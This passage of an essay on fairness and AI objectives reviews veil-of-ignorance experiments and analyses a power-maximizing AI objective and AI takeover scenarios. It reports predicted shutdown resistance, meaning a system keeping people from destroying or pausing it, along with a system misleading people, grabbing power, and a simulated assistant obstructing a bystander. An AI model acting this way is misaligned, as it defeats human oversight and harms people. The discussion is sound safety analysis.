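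The two large studies found much smaller effects than the first study, which probably overstated the effect. The fifth study matters most for deriving a moral principle from these results. Its participants saw the same charts of who would get what, but without the word "disadvantaged", and the veil no longer made a statistically reliable difference (P = 0.21). A study of that size could miss a modest effect, but the result suggests that people were responding partly to a description of who needed help, and not only to the distribution of trees.

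The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices, and those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent, and political views for less than 3 per cent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness and does not only make them cautious.

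The comparison is less decisive than it looks. People gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just told an AI to help the disadvantaged will naturally say that this was fair. The risk measure came from a general questionnaire. The fairness measure was therefore much more likely to match people's choices, whatever their real motives. Harsanyi's account gives a separate reason to doubt that caution explains the result. It holds that people are cautious because each extra pound is worth less to them than the one before, and the value of a pound hardly changes over a range of £1.50. But the fourth study points toward caution, because participants who knew they were playing with bots still tended to help the disadvantaged, though a bot cannot suffer an unfair share.

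After the harvest, the researchers gave everyone a new field and asked whether they would make the same choice again. Some people who had gained from their principle would now lose by it. Among them, in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged stuck with that principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had chosen it knowing their field. For the principle of maximizing the harvest, the figures were only 29 and 33 per cent. This supports Rawls's expectation that people would stand by a principle they had chosen impartially. However, the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by being consistent.

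These results don't distinguish Policy B from Policy C, because participants chose between two principles and neither was a guaranteed minimum. A participant who wanted everyone to have a decent harvest, and didn't mind what happened beyond that, had to vote with the people who wanted the lowest harvest to be as high as possible. Helping the disadvantaged is also not quite the same as maximizing the minimum, since in the live game the assistant worked mainly for the two poorer fields and not only for the poorest. The researchers recommend testing principles that combine a guaranteed return with maximization.

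Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked participants what a good decision-maker, such as an assistive robot, should do for a group whose members have different tastes. The rule that best explained their answers was to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. When participants were told that they belonged to the group, their answers moved towards maximizing total satisfaction. The study was about satisfying people's tastes, though, which is very different from giving them the power to run their own lives.

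### When a floor is on the menu

Long before these studies with AI assistants, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer gave people the option that Weidinger's participants lacked. They first reported their results with Cheryl Eavey. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes 98 sessions with students at two American universities, one in Canada and one in Poland. In most sessions, five students discussed four rules for distributing income and had to agree unanimously on one: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a floor, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. If they chose a floor or a limit, they also had to set its size.

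The students first worked through sample problems like the one below. The figures are yearly household incomes in dollars for five income classes, and the mean gives each class equal weight.

| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32,000 | 27,000 | 24,000 | 13,000 | 12,000 | 21,600 |
| Second | 28,000 | 22,000 | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,000 | 20,000 |
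| Third | 31,000 | 24,000 | 21,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 | 21,200 |
| Fourth | 21,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 16,000 | 15,000 | 18,200 |

Maximizing the average income leads to the first distribution, maximizing the lowest income leads to the fourth, and setting a floor of $14,000 leads to the third. Moving from the first to the third raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by $400. Moving from the third to the fourth raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by another $3,000. The choice between Policies A, B and C is similar, because the second improvement for the least powerful person requires a far larger sacrifice than the first.

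In the group stage, the students didn't know which distributions were available or which income they would get. A group that agreed on a rule drew its payments from a distribution that fitted the rule, and a group that failed to agree got a distribution picked at random. Discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average and ended in a secret ballot.

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 78 per cent chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose the highest average with no floor. Only one chose Rawls's principle of maximizing the lowest income, which made it the least popular of the four. All seven groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the organizers had mistakenly cut discussion off after five minutes.

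The students' reasons resembled the arguments over Policy B. Many wanted nobody to go without food or shelter. "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry," said one who also wanted to be rich. Others worried that a high floor would give people less reason to work, or resented a cap on what they could earn. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who thought that Rawls's arguments actually support a strategy like buying insurance. People insure a house against fire because they could not bear to lose it, but they don't spend everything they have on making the worst outcome as good as possible.

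The groups agreed much more on having a floor than on how high it should be. The mean floor was $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland and $11,272 in Florida, all a little above the poverty level of about $10,000 that the researchers used for comparison. In Poland, it was $19,733. This spread supports Rawls's complaint that a social minimum is hard to set, but groups of strangers were able to set one in less than half an hour.

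Two features of the design probably favoured the floor. First, groups that must be unanimous tend to compromise, and a floor is the obvious compromise between someone who wants the highest average and someone who worries about the poor. Second, the booklet described Rawls's principle as one that considers "only the welfare of the worst-off individual" and said that nobody's income could rise unless the poorest gained too. That is stricter than the lexicographical version Rawls favoured, which allows gains that leave the poorest where they are. Weidinger's participants read a much more favourable description of a similar idea.

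Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether their set-up had produced the result. In some sessions they removed every reference to justice and spoke of rules for committees. In others they made the low incomes lower and the high ones higher, or credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to share losses from it, expecting that people who feared losing money would think harder about the lowest income. Of the 81 groups, including those in these variations, only one chose to maximize the lowest income.

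Other researchers who had people choose individually also found few who followed Rawls's principle. Teng, Yang and Wang report in a literature review that only 13.7 per cent of subjects in one experiment and 9 per cent in another behaved as the difference principle requires. Weidinger's team cite the first experiment, by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, in support of fairness, because people behind the veil gave the worst-off more weight when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves. Both readings are accurate, because many people give the worst-off extra weight but few consider only them.

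### Looking at the worst outcome

In a 2016 brain-imaging experiment by Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues, participants divided payoffs among three other people without a veil of ignorance, and separately chose lotteries for themselves. In *From risk to fairness*, a commentary on the experiment, Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016) report that most people used a similar strategy in both tasks. Those who raised the lowest share when dividing money also avoided lotteries with the worst possible payoffs, and those who preferred the largest total took gambles with higher expected winnings. People were more likely to protect the lowest payoff when choosing for others than for themselves.

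Both kinds of participant focused most on the worst outcome, including the ones who then chose the largest total. Kappes and colleagues take this as a common starting point that may lead in a Rawlsian direction. But someone applying a guaranteed minimum also has to look at the worst outcome first, to see whether it is above the floor, so we can't tell from this focus which rule a person applies next. The commentators add that the options in the experiment differed fairly little in total welfare, and they ask whether people would still protect the lowest payoff if doing so barely helped one person and greatly reduced the group's total welfare. Kameda's participants never had to make that choice, which is the one between Policies B and C.

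Later experiments don't settle whether people are more protective of others. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest*, participants divided resources among other people, and 73.2 per cent of the time they passed over the option with the highest total. Their choices and the paths of their computer mice suggested that they cared more about the lowest share than about how spread out the shares were. But in *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*, people who made risky choices for others, with no stake of their own, came closer to choosing by the average outcome. The results may differ because particular people lose out in the first case, while each person faces a gamble in the second. Otsuka draws this distinction by comparing two children with one child who has an even chance of either life.

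The most recent of these experiments concerns harm and comes closest to distinguishing a floor from a maximum. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 68 people decided how long others would hold a hand in very cold water (a cold-pressor test). In each of 150 trials, the participant could assign the test to one person, or assign a shorter or equal time to each of three or four people, usually with more time in total. For example, they might choose between 90 seconds for one person and 40 seconds for each of four, or 160 seconds in total.

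On average, participants spared the single person in 59 per cent of trials, which added about 68 seconds to the total time suffered. They were more likely to spare her the longer she stood to suffer. The best-fitting model of their choices had separate measures of how much weight a participant gave to the worst-off person relative to the total, and how much harm to one person the participant considered acceptable. Models in which people cared only about the worst-off person, or only about the total, fitted much worse.

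The second quantity is roughly the level of suffering past which a participant starts to object on one person's behalf. This threshold varied from participant to participant, and in the model, crossing it counts against an option without ruling it out. The typical participant therefore traded off the minimum against the average, with a threshold in mind, rather than maximizing either one alone.

### Why the veil can also favour the greater total

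Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used the same device as Weidinger and got what looks like the opposite result. People who had first thought through a problem from behind a veil later made more utilitarian choices. This held for a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a real donation to a more or less effective charity, and a policy for self-driving cars. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that people were anchoring on their first answer. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, by Greene, Huang and Bazerman, argues that the findings support consequentialism, the family of views that judge actions by their results.

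The conflict comes mostly from how the experiments are set up. These dilemmas typically offer a choice between saving five people and saving one. Behind the veil, someone who might be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of living if she saves the five and a one-in-six chance if she doesn't. Somebody dies in both cases, so the worst outcome is the same and the maximin rule doesn't favor either choice. The choices differ only in how many people live, and people choose to save more. The lexicographical version of Rawls's rule, which compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, also favors saving the five.

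The same team later applied the veil to the shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 414 people in one study and 1,276 in a repeat considered whether to favour younger patients. Those who imagined not knowing their own age favoured the young more, and older participants went from opposing this priority to supporting it. These choices are consistent with maximizing years of life, but equally with giving priority to the worst-off, because a patient who dies at 25 has had less life than one who dies at 65. We therefore can't tell from the result which principle people were following.

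| Experiment | Good at stake | Could people choose a floor? | Typical choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Small cash bonus | No | Help the disadvantaged |
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | Cash, described as yearly income | Yes | Highest average above a floor |
| Zoh and colleagues | Time in cold water | No | Spare the single person, narrowly |
| Huang and colleagues | Mostly lives | No | Greater total |

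When a good comes in amounts, as money does, people can help those at the bottom a little at modest cost, and many do. When it is all or nothing, as life is, nobody can soften the worst outcome, and people save as many as they can. An AI system's decisions about power could be of either kind. Extending someone's access to transport changes her power by degrees, but closing one of several accounts during a security breach may leave one person with nothing whichever account is chosen, so a rule about the minimum can't guide the choice.

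The other big influence on people's choices is which options they are given. Participants in Weidinger's tree-harvesting experiment had to choose between helping the disadvantaged and maximizing the total, and they chose to help the disadvantaged. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could also choose a floor, or guaranteed minimum, and they did. If Weidinger's participants would also have chosen a floor, the two results are consistent, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's is the better guide to what people prefer when all three options are available.

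### What a vote behind the veil can establish

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that philosophers have failed to agree on justice because each reasons from a single point of view. They also think that a rule has some ethical standing if varied groups of people choose it under impartial conditions. They therefore checked whether the students' backgrounds explained their choices. The Polish students differed significantly from the North Americans in their economic hopes, their attitudes to minorities and their views on luck. Yet in matching sessions, nine of twelve Polish groups and all fourteen North American groups chose a floor.

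That is good evidence that the preference isn't specific to one country, but not that it is right. People behind a veil can share a mistake, and all of these were university students who knew their own talents and prospects, which Rawls's parties do not. In a Nautilus article, members of the DeepMind team say that experiments like theirs can't determine the principles for AI on their own, and that democratic processes are needed for that. Their participants all lived in one country, and they told Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, that other researchers should repeat the work in other regions and cultures and with other uses of AI.

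The stakes are also tiny. The students earned a dollar for every $10,000 of imaginary income in the sample rounds, so a good rule might pay a person at the bottom only 70 cents more than a bad one. We can't infer from this how people would choose if they had to live with the result for the rest of their lives. Larger stakes might push them towards maximin, because a ruined life is worse than a small payment, or away from it, because everyone else would lose more too. The sessions with $40 at risk weakly suggest that people still choose a floor when the stakes are higher, but $40 is far less than what a person could lose over a lifetime.

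### What people give up to stay in charge

Money is a poor stand-in for power if people value making decisions for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports experiments on how much the right to decide is worth to people apart from the results it brings them.

If people do value control in this way, designers have a reason to treat power as a good in its own right. An assistant that made slightly better decisions than its user, and raised her income by 5 per cent, might still leave her worse off by her own standards. But someone who would pay something to keep control does not necessarily value it above everything else.

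How much people value deciding also depends on the setting. In one experiment, teams that agreed easily valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, and often the researchers could not detect that they valued it at all. Teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. A separate study, *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, examines the question in France and Japan.

All of these people had plenty of other choices in their lives, so the amount they would pay for one more decision is weak evidence of what someone with almost none would pay for her first. To measure that, a researcher could put people behind a veil of ignorance and have them choose how to divide decision rights among four strangers, with menus like those of Policies A, B and C. Their choices would show how much more the first bit of power is worth than the eighth, which is the figure missing from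 Harsanyi's calculation.

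## AI objectives that give priority to the least powerful

The experiments don't establish how much more a person's first bit of power matters than her eighth. An AI designer who uses Heitzig and Potham's objective must still assume an answer when she chooses a value for the inequality aversion ξ.

### From goals to a single score

Heitzig and Potham assume that the AI system has a list of possible goals for each person, a model of how the world changes, and a model of how people would act if they had each goal. The system uses these to calculate C, a person's discounted chance of reaching a goal, which is then used to measure their power. C takes into account the mistakes the person is likely to make, what other people will probably do and what the system plans to do. If the discount factor is 0.99 per time step and a person has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a goal in exactly ten steps,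 C is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81.

The squared Cs give her individual power in bits, I, as before. The system then combines everyone's power into one aggregate:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum has one term for each person, which measures how disempowered that person is. If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, their term is 1/k^ξ. At ξ = 1, the term is 1 for a person with one attainable goal, ½ for a person with two and 1/256 for a person with 256. P is higher when the sum is smaller.

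Two more formulas extend P into the future. One adds up P over time, discounting later moments and penalizing futures in which power fluctuates, and the other penalizes uncertainty. The system then maximizes the result "softly", so it usually takes the best action but sometimes a worse one. Another parameter controls how often. If the designer sets it to 5, the system is 32 times as likely to take an action as an alternative that scores one bit lower. Heitzig and Potham prefer soft maximization because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that maximized it fully might greatly damage those aspects.

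### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for P from axioms, conditions they want any such score to meet. Several are standard in welfare economics. The score depends on how much power people have but not on who they are. It rises whenever someone gains power and nobody loses any, and it changes continuously. If a person has the same power under two policies, the comparison between the policies doesn't depend on how much power that is. The score must therefore depend on a sum with one term, f(I), for each person.

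Delay invariance then narrows down f. If everything that everyone wants took equally longer to reach, the ranking of policies should stay the same. A uniform delay lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits, and only three kinds of curve leave the ranking unchanged: one that gets steeper as power grows, a straight line, and −2^(−ξI), which rises steeply at first and then levels off towards zero. The straight line ranks policies by their average number of bits.

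Heitzig and Potham exclude the steepening curve and the straight line with further axioms:

- Disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power to the population leaves the score unchanged.
- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score, provided they don't swap places.
- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

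The proof uses either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to pick the curve that levels off, but disempowerment focus alone is enough. If an all-powerful person adds nothing to the sum, f must approach zero as power grows, whereas the other two curves grow without limit.

Someone who wants to maximize average power therefore has to reject disempowerment focus. She can argue that a very powerful newcomer is good because the newcomer raises the average. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, any newcomer with less than unlimited power lowers P by adding a positive term to the sum. A system that could influence the number of people would score higher with fewer of them. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in very large settings, and this would be one.

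They say they demand strong inequality aversion because human disempowerment is their main worry. So the axioms show what that worry implies, but give someone who favours the average no reason to share it.

The axioms also exclude maximizing the minimum, because they require every gain to count and the lowest figure doesn't rise when only a better-off person gains. The lexicographical version counts every gain but isn't continuous, since the smallest gain at the bottom outweighs any loss higher up. Maximizing the average while guaranteeing a minimum isn't continuous either, because the score drops abruptly when anyone falls below the floor. Daskal's argument about continuity, which concerned how people weigh terrible risks, is therefore relevant here.

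### One person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham prove a corollary about how strictly the formula protects a person's last bit. Suppose k + 1 people have one bit each. Each adds 2^(−ξ) to the sum, for a total of (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If the system takes one person's bit away and gives the other k people more power, her term rises to 1. The others' terms shrink but never reach zero, so the new sum is greater than 1. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the old sum was 1 or less, so the change makes things worse however much the others gain.

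At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for her loss, but large gains to two others can. At ξ = 2, even gains to three others cannot make up for it. For her loss to outweigh any gains to everyone else on Earth, about eight billion people, ξ must be about 33.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which contains the earlier version of the objective, set ξ at 1 so that the system would have no incentive to take away someone's last binary choice. This setting is fairly mild for people with many options. If two people have the same large number of options and one person loses an option, giving the other two more is enough to make up for it. If the other person starts with twice as many options, it takes five.

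The protection at ξ = 1 is also weaker than it sounds, because the system maximizes softly. Suppose two people have one bit each, and the system could reduce one to zero and raise the other to ten. The sum would go from 1 to about 1.001, so P would fall by only 0.0014 bits. If the softness parameter were 5 and only the immediate result counted, the system would be almost as likely to do this as not. At ξ = 2, P would fall by one bit and the odds against this choice would be 32 to 1.

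The corollary assumes that everyone starts with one bit. The protection is much stronger when other people start with more, because their terms are already small and further gains can shrink them only slightly. At ξ = 1, if the others have eight bits each, it takes gains to more than 128 people to make up for one person's last bit. If they have 34 bits each, even unlimited gains to all eight billion would not be enough. Power in unconnected parts of life adds up, so 34 bits is only 34 separate yes-or-no choices, which most adults make in a day or two. A designer who reads the corollary literally and sets ξ at 33 may therefore be asking for far more protection than she needs.

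### The same four people

In the example of Policies A, B and C, the system prefers whichever policy has the smallest sum.

| ξ | Sum under A | Sum under B | Sum under C | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 2.78 | 3.14 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.25 | B |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.44 | C |

The axioms are therefore compatible with all three policies, and the designer chooses the policy when she chooses ξ.

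The answer also depends on how finely she describes people's goals. She could rewrite the list so that each person's power comes out at twice as many bits, for instance by adding a second set of choices that mirrors the first, without changing anyone's life in a way that matters. Because 2^(−0.5 × 2I) = 2^(−1 × I), a system with ξ = 0.5 would then behave as it did with ξ = 1 on the old list, and it would switch from B to C. A ξ of 1 therefore has no fixed meaning until the designer has settled the list of goals.

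Heitzig and Potham know that the list of goals can distort the results. They suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal, so that the designer no longer chooses the list. The problem would remain, though, because she would still decide how much detail the model of the world contains.

### Averaging and maximin in one formula

The curve −2^(−ξI) is Arrow's −U⁻ᵃ, where U is 2^I, the number of attainable goals, and a is ξ. For a fixed population, Harsanyi's chooser would therefore agree with the system about every policy if this curve were her utility function. So ξ, which Heitzig and Potham call inequality aversion, also measures how cautious one person is about her own power.

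This makes it easier to judge whether a value of ξ is reasonable. At ξ = 1, the first bit is worth ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, so the first is worth as much as all the later ones combined and 128 times as much as the eighth. In general, the first bit is worth 2^ξ − 1 times all the later ones combined, which restates the corollary.

The same curve determines which gambles a person would accept. Suppose she has one bit of power and someone offers her a gamble that would leave her with either unlimited power or no choices at all. She accepts if the probability of ending up with no choices is below 2^(−ξ).

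| ξ | Number of others whose gains cannot make up for one person's last bit | Highest risk of losing everything that a person with one bit would take for unlimited power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | about 1 in 8.6 billion |

For someone who starts with J bits instead of one, the limit is 2^(−ξJ). A person with 34 bits and a ξ of 1 would refuse unlimited power if it came with a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing everything. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk has a ξ below about 20/J, which is 0.6 for a person with 34 bits and 0.2 for a person with 100. A designer who estimated ξ from people's answers about such gambles would probably get a value well below 1 if the list of goals was detailed. Whether the system then did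 anything like maximizing the minimum would depend on how much people's power differed.

Maximin is Arrow's limit of unlimited caution, and a finite ξ approximates it. With n people, the system must prefer the policy with the higher minimum whenever the two minimums differ by more than (log2 n)/ξ bits, no matter what happens to everyone else. At ξ = 1, this margin is two bits for four people and about 33 bits for eight billion. The margin approaches zero as ξ increases.

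Other researchers use similar families of objectives for AI. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on how generative AI tools should communicate with their users, uses a single parameter for aversion to inequality. A value of 0 maximizes total utility, 1 maximizes the product of everyone's utilities, and infinity gives maximin. If a person's utility is the number of goals she can attain, ranking by average bits corresponds to a value of 1, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow only values above 1.

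Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at each moment, then combine the moments. Suppose two people could either take turns, one having eight bits while the other has none, or have two bits each all the time. At ξ = 1, the sum at each moment is about 1.004 if they take turns and 0.5 if they don't. The system favors the lower sum, so it never lets them take turns. An alternative in the paper's appendix works out each person's power over her lifetime, then combines the lifetimes. If its aversion to ups and downs over time is low enough, this version ranks taking turns higher, which brings it closer to Rawls's lifetime view. Heitzig and Potham chose to combine people first mostly for practical reasons, including that this order gives a running measure of humanity's power and makes the system easier to train.

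### Why protect the last bit so strongly?

Heitzig and Potham say that consequentialist, duty-based and virtue-based ethics all support a duty to empower others, especially those with little power, and they cite Amartya Sen, Thomas Hill Jr and Martha Nussbaum respectively. Their measure of power draws on Sen's capability approach. They admit that their level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, an idea they take from the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. They cite neither Rawls nor Harsanyi and don't claim that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose their objective, so anyone who wants to defend it on Rawlsian grounds has to supply that argument.

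Minimal rights give a reason to guarantee everyone a minimum, but they don't obviously give a reason to keep favouring whoever has least once everyone has that minimum, as the formula does. The formula does this because of delay invariance, which requires that a uniform loss of bits not change the ranking. A uniform gain then can't change it either, so only the gaps between people matter.

Suppose everyone in the four-person example had ten more bits. Under Policy A, the first person could attain 1,024 goals and the others 262,144 each. Under Policy C, she could attain 4,096 and they could attain 16,384 each. Everyone would have many choices under either policy, yet a system with ξ = 1 would still choose C, as it did when she had only one goal. The formula depends only on how far she is behind the others, so it does not express a right to at least one real choice, which concerns how much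 power a person has.

Raising ξ to protect a person's last bit makes this worse. At ξ = 33, the system would raise the least powerful person from 1 bit to 1.1 bits even if it had to cut about 7.7 billion other people from 256 goals to four. A designer who wanted only to protect the last bit could make that protection a separate rule and avoid this trade.

Heitzig and Potham discuss using power as a constraint. The system could pursue some other aim, such as helping its current user, provided that long-term aggregate human power doesn't fall. This would protect the aggregate but not any particular person's power. Since the score doesn't depend on who has the power, the system could take one person's last bit and give it to someone who had none without changing the aggregate. To guarantee each person a minimum, the designer would need a separate limit for each of them. Heitzig and Potham warn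 that even the aggregate limit may sometimes be impossible to meet, and a separate limit for everyone would be harder still.

### How such a system would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out what their objective would lead a system to do in several simple models, and many of the results are reassuring. The system would usually split money equally between two people. It would also make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. These commitments would reduce the dependence on another's discretion that worries Pettit, although the system would decide what to commit to.

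The system would also ask for confirmation before acting. Suppose a person wants it to do one of two things and gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. If the system acts at once, her score for each goal (the C from earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99) is about 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises the score to about 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay, so the system asks once and then obeys.

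The system would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus, but the limit can be oddly high. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives an ideal menu of 19 options, from which she would get what she wanted only about 53 per cent of the time. With five options she would get it 83 per cent of the time. Many people would prefer the shorter menu, but the measure rates her as less powerful with it.

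Some of the predictions are more worrying. The system might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty to discourage this. The system might also gain more power than it gives, for example by doing research whose results only it could understand. The objective has no term for the system's own power, so it would penalize this only if people lost power as a result. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this would be a problem if people's power was growing too. They also say they haven't examined people's ability to affect one another's power, which is much of what Rawls meant by authority.

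The system would tend to prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It would usually let them pause it, unless it expected them to do so too often or thought they relied on it too much. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, a person has 100 bits while the system is running and 90 while it is paused, and a working pause button is worth one more bit. The system keeps the button working if it expects to be paused less than about one step in 11.

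Their calculation seems to be wrong, because it raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the objective raises 2 to a multiple of the number of bits. Under the objective's formula, with ξ and the aversion to fluctuations over time both set to 1, the limit is about one step in 1,000. The system would leave a destroy button working only if the chance of someone using it was below about one in 400,000 per step.

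The corrected figures also show that raising ξ has an unwelcome side effect. If the designer doubles it to 2, the system tolerates a pause in only about one step in 350,000. A pause temporarily reduces the person's power, and a larger ξ penalizes moments of lower power more heavily. This happens even though her power falls only from 100 bits to 90 in this example, which leaves her far from having no choices. So, at least in a one-person model, a stronger priority for low power makes the system harder to switch off, and this difficulty grows with how much the system helps people.

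Heitzig and Potham propose making the system assume that it might break down at any time, or become corrupted and start working against people. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it too much. Pausing the system would probably do less harm as a result, since people would depend on it less.

### Simulations with more than one person

The 2025 version of the objective was simulated with ξ set at 1. A robot and a person share a small grid, and a locked door keeps the person from reaching a green square. The robot doesn't know that she wants to get there. It learns by trial and error, and its only reward depends on how many squares she can reach and how reliably. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The simulation shows that a robot can learn to help someone without knowing her goal, but it doesn't test the priority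 for the least powerful because it includes only one person. The 2026 paper contains no simulation and defers empirical tests to a companion paper.

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) simulated two people in a grid, a user whom an assistant was trying to help and a bystander. The assistant's aim was to increase the user's "empowerment", a measure of how much her actions affect where she ends up, and it ignored the bystander. In one layout, the assistant freed the user by pushing aside a box near a narrow hallway, which left the box blocking the bystander's way out. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so increasingly often as training went on. Nobody had told it to hinder the bystander, and the two people weren't competing, since both could stand on the goal square at once.

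The researchers made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In these 106, they tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander gained empowerment in 52 per cent of them and wasn't significantly affected in the rest. The bystander reached the goal more often, but the user reached it less often than with an assistant that served the user alone.

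The sum, which is the rule behind Policy A, was enough to protect the bystander here. Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have been equally well off if the assistant had moved aside without pushing the box. Harming the bystander benefited no one, so any objective that gave the bystander some weight would favor avoiding it. These results are good evidence that an AI system should count everyone it affects, but much weaker evidence about how much extra weight the least powerful should get.

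In the hallway layout, too, the user was the least powerful person at first, trapped in a corner with less empowerment and less reward than the bystander. A system that gave priority to whoever had least would have begun by freeing the user, as the user's own assistant did, and would have turned to the bystander only after the bystander fell behind. It would probably not have blocked the hallway for long, but this is untested because the researchers didn't vary the weight on the worse-off person.

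The problem also appeared only in their layouts that had a bottleneck, and they designed the original layouts by hand, so 106 out of 110 isn't an estimate of how often real assistants would disempower bystanders. A test of ξ would need three or more people with unequal starting positions, and layouts in which helping the weakest left the others worse off. Researchers could then train assistants with ξ at 0.1, 1 and 10 and compare them with one that maximized the average while keeping everyone above a floor.

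## Whether the risk of losing control to AI strengthens the case for maximin

Heitzig and Potham's formula determines whose power counts for more when an AI system can help one person at another's expense, but its motivation is the worry that people in general will lose power to AI. A chooser behind the veil who feared that outcome would want to know whether it was less likely under Policy C than under Policies A and B.

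### What there is to lose

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, starts by distinguishing power over other people from the power to do things. The power to do things is close to what a count of attainable goals measures, and a person can gain it without anyone else losing anything. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer, both she and her patients gain this kind of power.

Bales describes three ways in which people could lose power to AI systems. The first is domination, in which the systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over a team is legitimate because the players consent to it and the coach uses it for their good. The second is incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build good lives. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course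 of civilisation.

Option-based power measures incapacitation well, because a person who can't get food or shelter can attain few goals, but it barely measures disenfranchisement. Suppose a million people vote in an election that is otherwise a toss-up. One extra vote raises the chance of that voter's preferred result from 50 per cent to about 50.04 per cent. If she can attain 256 other goals, losing her vote lowers her power by a few millionths of a bit. Since this is true of every voter, a system could replace the election with a coin toss and barely change anyone's score.

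AI systems could gain power without disempowering humans. Bales argues that a system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering with it. A weak system would fail, and a very strong one might gain nothing from people's labour and have nothing to fear from them, so this danger is greatest at some level in between. A system might also find it safer to pay people than to force them. Systems with large, long-term goals would be the most worrying, because they would have a reason to suppress even minor interference and to direct a whole civilisation's resources. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such AI speculative.

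Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their support. Competition could push companies and governments to replace people with AI one task at a time, which would weaken that reason. Workers would also lose their main source of income, and with it their influence as consumers. Companies that profited from the change could spend the money persuading voters and governments to allow more of it.

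Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but decide less and less of what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either could be permanent, since people would have lost the means to change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

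A guaranteed minimum of personal options would protect people from absolute disempowerment, if someone could enforce it. But relative disempowerment could become complete without lowering anyone's score for personal options, so a system that maximized either the minimum or the average score would not try to prevent it.

### Three outcomes with the same minimum

Losing control to AI can mean three different outcomes, depending on who loses. In an AI takeover, everyone loses power. In a concentration of power, the few people who control AI gain power at everyone else's expense. In the third outcome, most people may do well while some are left behind. The table below shows a simple version of each for four people.

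| Outcome | Bits for each person | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentration | 0, 0, 0, 40 | 10 | 0 |
| One person left behind (as under Policy A) | 0, 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 0 |

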